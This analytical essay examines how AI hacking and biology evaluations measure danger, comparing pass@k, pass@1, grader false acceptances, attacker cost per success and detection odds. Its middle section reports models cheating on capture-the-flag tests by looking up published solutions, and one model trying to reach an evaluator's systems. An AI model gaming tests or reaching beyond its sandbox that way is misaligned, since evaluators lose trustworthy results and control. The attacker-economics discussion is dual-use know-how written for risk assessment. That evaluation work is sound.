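When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote at a much lower p, provided that the model's mistakes are scattered. If the model is right in 20% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a large enough vote will almost certainly be right, but it will almost certainly be wrong if 30% of attempts give the same wrong answer.

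Across a benchmark, voting helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so the average score can level off or fall. That is why voting stopped improving in the MATH experiments by Brown and colleagues while pass@k kept rising.

Voting is least useful on the tasks where pass@k and pass@1 differ most. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, fifty attempts contain one right answer on average, and any wrong answer that appears twice will get more votes. Voting also requires answers that a computer can compare. Two attempts at a multiple-choice question often match, but two exploits or two laboratory plans almost never do.

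The attacker could instead ask AI judges to vote on each result, but this helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed eight AI judges' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and success hardly changed. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where using nine verdicts instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

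According to Iyengar, a larger panel lowers the cap exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. When he pooled all the answers on MATH-500, the factors were 1.05 and 1.03 respectively, so the larger panel was slightly harmful by this test.

Best-of-n uses a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict and keeps the attempt with the highest score. As n grows, the winning score gets closer to the top of the scale, so success depends on how often the highest scores go to correct answers. One combined score, built from many judges and scoring models, raised success on MATH-500 to between 86% and 93%, compared with about 81% for the AI judges. On GPQA, the same score achieved only about 43% success, worse than asking a single judge once, and an attacker could not have predicted this from tests on mathematics alone.

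### Checking success in hacking and in biology

Many hacking tasks come with an almost perfect verifier. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan argues that an agent can make good use of very large amounts of computing if it can search for a solution without human help and check it automatically, quickly and accurately. He considers exploit writing an ideal case, because an exploit makes a program do something it shouldn't be able to do, and a computer can check whether that happened.

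He tested this on a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript code. An automatic check ran each exploit and looked for an effect that QuickJS could not produce in normal operation. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 produced more than 40 distinct exploits that passed, across six sets of restrictions. GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six and Opus 4.5 under four. The false acceptance rate was close to zero, because a broken exploit had almost no chance of producing the effect. The hidden string in a capture-the-flag task works similarly, because a model is very unlikely to guess it.

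Success is harder to check when a model looks for flaws than when it exploits them, because a report of a flaw is only a claim. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes an earlier test in which Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 100 times on code containing a flaw he already knew about. He counted 8 runs that found it, 66 that reported no flaw and 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, so at least one count must be slightly off.) With a p of 8%, pass@10 is 57%. But only about 22% of the reports were genuine, so someone who didn't know the answer would have to check four or five reports for each genuine one. They could do this by trying to trigger each reported flaw, which is a test a computer can run.

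A plan for making a biological or chemical weapon has no such signal. A novice lacks the expertise to check it, and probably lacks a laboratory to test it in.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how well experts can check laboratory plans. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. In one of their biology tests, the task was to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. An expert who did better than 80% of the other experts answered only 54% of the questions correctly, even though they knew that something was wrong.

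As a rough illustration, suppose someone checks a model's plans about as well as that expert, missing the problem in 46% of the flawed plans, and suppose they accept 90% of the good ones. If a fifth of the plans are good, pass@10 is 89%, but they would succeed at most 33% of the time by acting on the first plan they accept. A novice would do worse. Pass@k can therefore greatly overstate what a novice gains from a model in biology, and pass@1 is more accurate for someone who cannot judge the plans at all.

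This argument applies only to people who can't run trials. A well-funded group with trained biologists and a laboratory can test several plans. For them, each false acceptance uses up time and materials but doesn't cap their chance of success.

Wallace and colleagues measured hacking and biology differently, which fits this contrast, though they don't explain their choice this way. For the hacking competitions they reported pass@12, because a real attacker could keep retrying an exploit until it worked. They also plotted pass@k and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to reach 75% on the professional-level tasks. For biology they reported scores on sets of questions, without a pass@k curve. They tried using more computing on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, through majority voting, but scores didn't improve.

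They also tested whether the model could act as its own verifier in hacking. At each step, the model proposed several actions and chose the one it rated best, but this led to only minor gains. Pass@k for the same model kept rising with more attempts, because a correct flag identifies a success without relying on the model's judgement.

### The evaluator's grader is also a verifier

An evaluator needs a grader to mark each attempt as a pass or a fail, and its mistakes affect pass@k much more than pass@1. A grader that wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts adds at most one percentage point to pass@1. For pass@k, a single false pass is enough to mark the whole task as solved. If the model can't do the task at all and the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

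$$1-(1-f)^k$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) calculates that a grader with a 1% false acceptance rate would mark an impossible task as solved 39.5% of the time after 50 attempts. A grader as unreliable as the verifier in the example above (t = 90%, f = 5%) would turn a true pass@50 of 64% into a reported 97%.

A grader that is too strict distorts pass@k much less than one that is too lenient. If a strict grader misses 10% of real successes, the model will often succeed again on another attempt and get credit for it. More attempts therefore reduce the effect of missed successes but increase the effect of false ones, so in a test for dangerous capabilities, pass@k with a lenient grader will overstate the danger.

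Even a grader that checks for an exact string can pass an attempt in which the model cheated by finding the string without doing the hacking. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. The agents had web access, and people had already published solutions to the tasks. An AI judge read the record of every run, a program searched the records for suspicious commands and searches, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

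When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved it. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but solved only two of them without cheating. On five of the tasks, all 40 passes across the models involved cheating.

The lower figure probably understates what the models could do, because a model that looks up an answer might have found it unaided. When the researchers repeated the runs with a short instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean solutions to 20, and the average rate of clean solutions rose to 36.0%. Searching for a published solution also counts as cheating even if the search finds nothing, so some of the excluded passes may have been the model's own work.

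Kouremetis and colleagues ran each model once per task under each instruction, so their figures show the effect of cheating on pass@1. The effect on pass@k would be larger. On one of the five tasks without a clean solution, 7 of the 22 models passed by cheating, or about 32%. If a model had that chance of a false pass on every attempt, it would have a 98% chance of at least one false pass in ten attempts, and the task would count as solved. That would be almost no evidence of how the model would perform against a real target, for which nobody has published a solution.

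A model can also cheat by attacking the test itself, for example by searching the evaluation software for the answer. This may be worrying in its own right, but it doesn't show that the model can do the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible to solve legitimately. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. It failed, but if it had succeeded, an automatic grader could have recorded a pass.

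Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. At that rate, about 78% of sets of ten runs would include at least one attempt to cheat. Asking the model doesn't reliably reveal cheating, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time. AISI has people review the records of its published evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results.

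How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a published result. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can do a task at all can read the attempts the grader passed and stop at the first genuine success. To estimate pass@k from n attempts, they need the number of genuine successes, so they have to check all the passes, or at least a sample of them. Checking the failures matters less, unless the grader often misses real successes.

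**Disagreement between graders.** Many answers can't be checked against an exact string, so the choice of grader can determine the result. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, and collected 100 answers to each using the model's default settings. With one answer per request, none of their three graders recorded a success. With 100 answers, the share of requests with at least one success depended heavily on the grader.

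| Grader | What counts as a success | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| Trained classifier | The classifier gives the answer a high risk score | 80% |
| AI judge (Qwen3-30B) | The answer doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing enough | 50% |
| Informal human review | One author considers the answer a success | About 42% |

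Keyword matching does badly here because it counts incoherent text as compliance. Even if only 3% of the model's answers were harmless nonsense without a refusal phrase, keyword matching would record a success on 95% of requests after 100 answers to each. In the same study's main experiment, one method of getting around safeguards had a success rate of 96.0% according to keyword matching and 2.7% according to the AI judge. For one model, most of the answers the researchers reviewed merely repeated the request.

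The AI judge's 50% may also be too high. Its instructions tell it to choose the higher score when in doubt, and the researchers kept only its highest score among the 100 answers to each request. The human reviewer found successes on about 21 of the 50 requests, and the judge found 25. If the human reviewer was right, at least four of the judge's 25 were false. But the reviewer had no fixed criteria, and nobody has measured the judge's accuracy on these answers, so the study can't establish the true rate. Even the lowest estimate is far above the zero recorded with one answer per request, so repeated attempts probably produced some genuinely harmful answers.

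## What a retry costs the attacker

Pass@k with a large k describes a real threat only if attackers can afford many attempts and failures do them no lasting harm. The price of running a model determines how many attempts they can buy, though the target's defences largely determine how many of those they get to make.

### The expected cost of a success

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying until one works will need 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is c/p. Evaluators estimate it by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for language models in general. Like pass@k, the expected cost per success assumes independent attempts, and it is infinite for a task the model can never solve.

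Irregular illustrates the measure with a leading model's results on two of its hacking challenges. One involves a misused cryptographic scheme. The other requires the model to move between machines in a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
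| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The success rate on the network challenge is more than twice that on the cryptography challenge, but a success costs over four times as much. Irregular limited runs to 100 steps for cryptography and 1,000 for the network, which explains part of the difference.

Successful runs are cheaper than average because a run ends when the model reaches its goal, while failed runs often continue until they hit the limit. Quoting only the price of the winning run therefore makes an attack look too cheap. In Heelan's exploit experiments, the run that solved the hardest task cost about $50, but he ran four agents in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150.

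Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a task as practically solved if a success has a manageable price, however low the success rate. The $224 price for the cryptography challenge is an average, and an unlucky attacker will spend much more. Half of attackers would succeed within 41 runs, for at most $156, but more than a third would still not have succeeded after 59 runs, having spent $224. A 95% chance of success takes about 175 runs and $667 on the cryptography challenge, and 71 runs and about $2,850 on the network challenge. When p is small, an attacker who wants to be 95% sure of success needs a budget of roughly three times the expected cost.

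An attacker with $1,000 could afford 262 runs at the cryptography challenge, which give a 99% chance of at least one success. The same money would buy only 24 runs at the network challenge, which give a 64% chance, even though a success there costs slightly less than $1,000 on average.

The estimate is also imprecise if it rests on few successes. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs for each challenge, but one success in 24 would produce almost exactly the network challenge's rate. With that result, the 95% confidence interval for p would run from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from $190 to about $38,000.

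If the model fails every attempt, the evaluator can still put a lower limit on the cost of a success. After n failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate p is about 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the money spent. An evaluator who spends $10,000 on failed attempts can be 95% confident that a success costs at least about $3,300 on average, while one who spends $200 can only set the limit at about $67.

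A single cost figure for several tasks can hide the expensive ones. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two tasks, at $1 per attempt, and succeeds 50 times on one and once on the other. The combined cost is $3.92 per success, but the easier task costs $2 per success and the harder one $100, so the combined figure is far too low for someone who needs to solve the harder task.

Attackers can also choose among models. Erol and colleagues define the "frontier" cost of solving a problem as the lowest expected cost across all available models and a human expert. Suppose a strong model costs $40 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a weak one costs $1 and succeeds 2% of the time. The strong model costs $200 per success on average and the weak one $50, so an attacker who can retry as often as needed would choose the weak model.

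### How the token budget changes the price

AISI and Irregular also published the cost of the runs in their joint study of longer attempts. AISI's runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens, averaged about $10, and all cost less than $60. Irregular's 1,000-step runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones. A few of the hardest approached $100. So $1,000 buys about 100 average AISI runs but only about ten of Irregular's most expensive ones. Retries are cheap for most of these tasks, but a criminal with little money could not afford hundreds of attempts at the longest ones.

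On the difficult challenges, the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget per attempt grew. Very short attempts rarely succeed, so the cost of each success includes many failed attempts, while very long ones mostly extend runs that have already gone wrong.

The success rates from the earlier example of dividing 50 million tokens produce such a curve. Suppose that tokens cost $1 per million, roughly what Heelan paid for Opus 4.5, and that every attempt uses its whole budget.

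| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost of an attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | $2 | $200 |
| 10 million | 12% | $10 | $83 |
| 50 million | 30% | $50 | $167 |

An evaluator who tested only the largest budget would report twice the cost that a well-informed attacker would pay. AISI therefore recommends calculating the cost at several budgets and finding the lowest. But an attacker who gets only one attempt should use the largest budget, because it has the highest success rate.

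Irregular's $965 may be too high for the same reason. Successful runs at the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, while the average run cost $40.18, so most of the money went on failures. If every successful run cost $15 or less, for example, an attacker who stopped all runs at $15 would pay at most $361 per success.

### What the price leaves out

Irregular warns that prices fall, so a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. It suggests repeating the tests regularly or reporting tokens alongside dollars. Erol and colleagues measured a similar trend in mathematics, where the lowest expected cost of solving complex problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. If hacking costs halved every four months, the $965 success would cost about $120 after a year, even if no new test showed a higher success rate.

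Costs also vary with the attacker's skill and tools, so Irregular recommends a safety margin to allow for better or cheaper methods than its own. It acknowledges that its tests don't measure the cost of attacking live systems, where active defences and monitoring could make success more expensive or prevent it.

A price is more informative when compared with what the attacker would otherwise pay. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main cyber risk from advanced models is a sharp fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be difficult. They count time, labour and expertise as costs, and also consider how easily an attacker can repeat a stage against other targets. On this view, a success that costs $965 is alarming if the same work would take a specialist a month, but unimportant if an existing tool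 does it for $50.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda likewise want evaluations to include economic measures, because criminals who want money are likely to adopt a tool that substantially cuts their costs. They also expect attackers to consider how much expertise the tool requires and whether it helps them evade defences, so a low computing bill is only one reason to expect misuse.

### Repeatable and stateful targets

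The expected cost per success assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker beyond the cost of the attempt, but this depends on the target. Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if it retains effects of earlier attempts that the attacker can't reverse. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, or a website may block the address an attack came from. A repeatable target, which they call non-stateful, either returns to its starting point or exists in many identical copies. One example is a program on the attacker's own computer.

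Heelan makes a similar distinction between problems an agent can solve offline and those it has to solve inside the real target. Writing an exploit is often an offline problem, and the attacker can use the finished exploit later. Getting into a live network, moving between its machines, keeping access and stealing data all require some trial and error in the network itself. One wrong action there can expose the attacker and end the operation. Heelan says his experiments provide less information about these tasks.

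Irregular's $224 price could be close to what a real attacker would pay, because an attacker can often work on a cryptographic weakness using their own copy of the program or data. The $965 price is for moving between machines, which normally happens inside someone else's network. It is realistic only if the network's owner neither notices nor reacts to about 23 failed runs.

Many consequences fall between a free retry and the end of the operation. An attacker may lose an account or an internet address and have to buy another. If each failure has a probability b of causing a loss that costs L to replace, the expected cost per success is

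$$\frac{c+(1-p)\,bL}{p}$$

Suppose each attempt costs $4 and succeeds 2% of the time. A success then costs an average of $200. If a tenth of failures also cost the attacker an account worth $50, the average rises to $445. The attacker can still effectively retry against the target at this higher price.

An attacker can also make a stateful target partly repeatable by practising on a copy. Wei and colleagues describe attackers who study a live system, build a copy and improve their agent on it, so the owner of the real system sees only the final attempt. How much this helps depends on how closely the copy matches the original, including any monitoring the attacker doesn't know about.

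### The chance of success before detection

Let d be the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign, for example because the owner notices and shuts the attacker out. If the attacker would otherwise continue indefinitely, their overall chance of success, S, has a simple formula. The next attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails without ending the campaign, and the attacker is back where they started, with the same chance S. So

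$$S=p+(1-p)(1-d)\,S$$

and solving for S gives

$$S=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

If every failure ends the campaign, d is 1 and S equals p, whose average over targets is pass@1. As d approaches zero, S approaches 1 for any task the model can do at all. The formula for an attacker with an unreliable verifier has the same form, with false acceptances in place of detection.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (p) and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected (d), the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.049), or 29%. Each attempt has a 6.9% chance of ending the campaign in either success or detection, so the attacker makes about 14.5 attempts on average. The model's pass@1000 is nearly 100%, but the attacker would almost never reach a thousand attempts.

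| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Overall success if p = 2% | Overall success if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 50% |
| 20% | 9% | 83% |
| 5% | 29% | 95% |
| 1% | 67% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.9% |

When p is small, the attacker has an even chance of eventually succeeding if d is about equal to p. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, each failure therefore needs to have more than about a 2% chance of ending the campaign to keep the attacker's chance below half. If the model succeeds half of the time, the attacker's chance is at least half even when the defender reacts to every failure.

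The formula assumes that d stays the same during the campaign. Some defences react to a fixed number of failures instead. If a target locks the attacker out permanently after five failures, the correct measure is pass@5, which is 9.6% when p is 2%. Suspicion may also build up, making the tenth failure riskier for the attacker than the first.

There are no good public measurements of d for real networks. Irregular notes that defenders have to find real attacks among harmless traffic and failed attempts, and that thorough monitoring can cost more than attacking. This suggests that d is low for many poorly defended organisations. It is presumably much higher for a bank with a full-time security team.

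*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker on simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. On a 6-machine network without a defender, the attacker captured all six flags within an hour. It captured four when a defender protected one machine, and none when every machine had its own defender or one defender controlled them all. On a 30-machine network, it captured 20 of 30 flags without a defender, 18 to 21 with a defender on one machine, and none in either setup that defended every machine.

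These results mostly show defenders lowering p by closing off weaknesses, rather than raising d by catching an attacker who has failed. Full coverage of the larger network worked by blocking so much traffic that no server could be reached. A real company couldn't do this without shutting down its own services, so the drop to zero probably overstates what a practical defence would achieve.

In a more complex company network, a defender based on Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster but failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker still took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as without a defender. Detecting an attack doesn't necessarily end it, so d has to measure how often a failure leads to an effective response.

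Some models now need few retries even on difficult ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier corporate range and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

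Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, that p is at least 78% on this range. At that rate, pass@1 and pass@k differ little, and even an attacker with one chance would probably succeed. But Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An alert defender could interrupt attempts that would otherwise succeed, so p could be much lower on a monitored network.

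### Attacks on many targets

An attacker who doesn't care which victim they get can move to another target after a failure. If they make one attempt at each of N targets, the expected number of victims is

$$N\times\text{pass@}1$$

where pass@1 is the average success rate over those targets. With 10,000 targets and a pass@1 of 2%, the attacker can expect 200 victims. Unlike pass@k, this figure doesn't depend on how difficulty varies between the targets. It is 200 if every target has a 2% chance of falling, and also if 2% of the targets always fall and the rest never do.

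If finding new targets takes no time or money, an attacker usually does better to move on after a failure than to retry the same target. When all targets are equally difficult, the choice makes no difference, because every attempt has the same chance of success. When difficulty varies, a failure is evidence that the current target is one of the harder ones. Suppose attempts always succeed against 2% of targets and never succeed against the rest. An attacker who makes up to 50 attempts at each of 200 targets will use almost 10,000 attempts and get about four victims. Trying 10,000 targets once each would get about 200.

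Pass@1 is useful for measuring mass attacks, in which the attacker tries each target once, as well as attacks that allow only one chance. Dividing the average cost of an attempt by pass@1 gives the expected cost per victim. At $10 per attempt and a pass@1 of 2%, that is $500. The calculation doesn't require targets to allow retries, but it does assume that a failure at one target doesn't warn the others, as it might if they share a security provider.

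The actual number of victims can differ greatly from the expected number. With 1,000 targets and a pass@1 of 0.1%, the expected number is one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one victim is 63%. If the targets all run the same software, the attacks may instead succeed or fail together, so the attacker is less likely to get any victims but may get hundreds.

Shared software can also make an attack much cheaper per target. An attacker who develops an exploit offline can use it against every target with the same flaw, so the retries are a one-time expense. If a working exploit costs $224 to find and 1,000 targets have the flaw, that is about 22 cents per target. Multiplying the number of targets by pass@1 would greatly underestimate the harm, because the attacker can reuse the first success. A software update that fixes the flaw would protect every target that installs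 it.

Computing may be the smallest part of the cost of a mass attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that scammers write emails most people will recognise as fraudulent so that only the most gullible reply. Presumably the expensive part is dealing with replies. A model that wrote more convincing emails could bring in more replies and still lose the scammer money.

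### Chains of steps

In a long attack, the success rates of the steps multiply. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) gives the general rule. If the steps are independent and step i succeeds with probability $q_i$, the chance of completing exactly n steps and failing at the next is

$$(1-q_{n+1})\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i$$

For ten steps with an 80% chance each, the chance of completing them all is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

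Retrying individual steps helps far more than restarting the chain. If the attacker can check each step and try it up to three times, the chance of passing a step rises from 80% to $1-0.2^3$, or 99.2%. The chance of completing all ten is then $0.992^{10}$, or about 92%. An attacker who restarts after each failure would need 23 attempts at the whole chain to reach the same chance. Restarting also takes about 42 step attempts per completed chain, compared with about 13 when the attacker retries only the failed step.

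Retrying a step works only if the attacker can tell that it failed and the network lets them try again. The detection formula applies to each step separately. If a failed step has a 5% chance of ending the attack and the attacker can otherwise keep trying, the chance of completing the chain is 88%. If half of failed steps end the attack, that chance falls to 31%.

Agents already retry steps within a single attempt, so the pass@1 of a long cyber range includes many small retries. AISI's corporate range doesn't penalize actions that would set off alarms, so agents can make these retries without penalty. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. If all the steps were independent and equally difficult, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, including any retries.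 A later version finished 6 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* also reports, which would require 98.4% per step. On a chain this long, raising the success rate of each step by about two percentage points would therefore double the rate of finishing.

Small risks of detection add up in the same way. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 2% chance of getting the attacker thrown out, even when the step succeeded. The attacker would survive all of them only 52% of the time, and a 30% success rate in the undefended test would become about 16%.

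### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model's provider can also penalize failures, because it can see the attempts, including those against a program on the attacker's own computer. Hundreds of similar runs against the same software may be easier to spot than one. If the provider closes the attacker's account and prevents them from opening another, the detection formula applies even though the target itself is perfectly repeatable. On the cryptography challenge, a 1% chance of a permanent ban after each failure would reduce the attacker's chance of success from near certainty to 63%. If the attacker can easily open new accounts, bans only make the attack more expensive.

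Nobody can cut off an attacker's access to a model they have downloaded. They can run it as often as their hardware allows and also modify it, as Wei and colleagues did. A weaker downloaded model may therefore be more useful than a stronger hosted one. If a hosted model succeeds in 10% of attempts and half of all failures lead to a permanent ban, the attacker's overall chance of success is 18%. With a downloaded model that succeeds in only 1% of attempts, they will almost certainly succeed on a repeatable target if they can pay for several hundred attempts.

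AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled and says the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment. An attacker using the hosted versions would face refusals, which lower p, and would risk losing access. A test without safeguards is closer to what an attacker can achieve with a downloaded model, because they can try to remove the safeguards themselves.

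### Pass@1 or cost per success

Pass@1 is most convincing as a measure of danger when the target is well defended and the attacker gets one chance. If a state-backed group is trying to enter a particular government network, one mistake may close off its access route, and discovery could have legal or political consequences. Irregular agrees that in such cases a high probability of success within a few attempts can matter more than cost. For this group, a model that succeeds in 60% of attempts is much more useful than one that succeeds in 2% at a hundredth of the price.

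An attacker with one chance at the real target can practise on a copy first, so a model's pass@1 on an unfamiliar range may underestimate the success rate of a well-prepared attack. It may also be too high, because most ranges have no defenders. Pass@1 is the right quantity when the attacker has only one chance, but evaluators are measuring it in the wrong conditions. It also leaves out the extra attempts that a slow or inattentive defender would allow.

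Pass@1 also makes it easier to compare models. Its expected value doesn't depend on how many attempts an evaluator makes, and it doesn't change when a provider cuts its prices. Pass@k at a large k may be close to 100% for several models that differ greatly in how often they succeed. However, two models with the same pass@1 can differ in ways that would matter to an attacker who can retry. One may be much more expensive than the other, or one may succeed only on a few easy tasks while the other has modest success on all of them.

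Expected cost per success is most useful for assessing criminals with limited money and many weakly defended targets. An evaluator can compare the cost of an attack with a criminal's budget and likely profit. The measure can also reveal a danger that success rates don't show. Irregular gives the example of a model that improves only by becoming 100 times cheaper, so an attack that cost $100,000 now costs $1,000. Pass@1 and pass@k for any fixed k would stay the same, but many more people could afford the attack.

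A computing price can look precise while omitting the attacker's largest burdens, such as skilled labour, replacement accounts or the consequences of being caught. It can also make a difficult attack look easy if a failure would end the attacker's access, because money can't then buy another attempt. Even when retries are unrestricted, the evaluator has to judge what a success is worth to the attacker. A price of $965 would hardly deter a gang that expects a ransom of $1 million, but paying it would make no sense for someone who hopes to steal $50 from each victim.

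## How published results change with the measure

Evaluators have published results on hacking under several measures, and some have switched measures between models. If they also publish how many attempts they made at each task and how many succeeded, a reader can convert the result into the measure that fits a particular attacker. Without those counts, the reader can usually work out only a range, and sometimes cannot work out even a range.

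### Choices of k up to 2025

Early hacking tests often counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, but each evaluator chose its own number of attempts. The table lists five choices from 2024 and 2025. The last column gives the chance that a model with a 5% success rate per attempt would get credit for a task.

| Evaluation | Attempts counted (k) | Chance of credit if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
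| Paper introducing Cybench | 3 | 14% |
| Paper introducing NYU CTF | 5 | 23% |
| UK and US government institutes' pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 | 10 | 40% |
| OpenAI's test of o3 | 12, from 16 attempts | 46% |
| Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 79% |

A model with this success rate on every task would score 14% under the rule in the Cybench paper and 79% under Anthropic's. The five scores plotted on one chart would look like rapid progress, even though the model is the same in each case. The real evaluations also differed in their tasks, token budgets and agent software, so k explains only part of the difference between their published scores.

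### Anthropic's move to pass@1

By April 2026 Anthropic was reporting an average instead. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's description of a new model and its tests) gives results on 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges. Anthropic ran 10 attempts at each challenge with Mythos Preview and 30 with each of three other models, then reported pass@1. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 attempts, so its pass@1 was 100%.

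For Mythos Preview, the choice of measure makes no difference, because the estimates of pass@10 and pass^10 are also 100%. For weaker models, it makes a large difference. A challenge that a model solves once in 30 attempts counts as solved under the rule used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but adds only 3.3% of a challenge to the total under the new one. A chart that mixed the two measures would therefore understate progress and might show a decline. Safety decisions are also at risk. If a developer set an indicative threshold of 50% using pass@30 and later switched to pass@1 without lowering it, a model would have to be much more capable to reach it.

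Anthropic warns that its Cybench figures may not match earlier ones because it found that some successful attempts had been graded as failures. Such errors lower pass@1 more than pass@30.

Anthropic now considers Cybench too easy to be informative about the best models, and prefers tests on real software. One is CyberGym, in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a general description. Anthropic gave each model one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65%.

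With so many tasks, chance variation between attempts moves the 83% by only about 2 points either way. But one attempt per task is not enough to tell how much a second would help. Opus 4.6's success rate within two attempts could be from 67%, if it always solves the same tasks, to 89%, if all the tasks are equally difficult. Two attempts with the older model might therefore beat one attempt with the newer model, or might do no better than one attempt with the older model.

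### What counts as a separate task

Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crash in Firefox 147 and asked it to build a working exploit, starting from one of them. It ran five attempts per category, or 250 in total, with the browser's sandbox and some other defences removed.

Almost every successful attempt by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. The 250 attempts were therefore closer to repeated attempts at one task than to five attempts at each of 50 tasks. Anthropic found that the model had used four flaws, but counting the categories solved at least once in five attempts would suggest that it could exploit dozens.

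The researchers then repeated the test without the two popular flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the other models, but Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than it had before. After reading a few records, they suspected that in the first test Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two flaws as promising, failed to exploit them and neglected easier ones. Only the first result matters to someone who wants any way into the browser, but a developer who has just fixed the two flaws needs the second.

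Before it built this test, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 exploited Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, a pass@1 below 1%. If there were 300 attempts, all at the same task, a random selection of 100 would include at least one of the two successes 56% of the time. An attacker working on their own copy of the browser could reasonably find a model with those odds useful, so the result is reassuring mainly for attacks that allow few attempts.

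### Best results and averages for the same model

The leaderboard for ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, reports two measures. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one as the highest level a model reached on each flaw in three attempts, and the other as the average number of 16 separate abilities the model demonstrated per attempt. A model that reaches a high level on one attempt but makes no progress on the other two will score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

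Cheng and colleagues also combined the attempts under the standard setup with those in which the software coached the model to use its full budget. The combined set has six attempts per flaw and gives four ways to describe how often Mythos Preview gained full control of the program.

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Average single attempt, standard setup | Between 24% and 36% |
| At least once in three attempts, standard setup | 18 of 41 flaws (44%) |
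| At least once in three attempts, with coaching | 16 of 41 flaws (39%) |
| At least once in all six attempts | 21 of 41 flaws (51%) |

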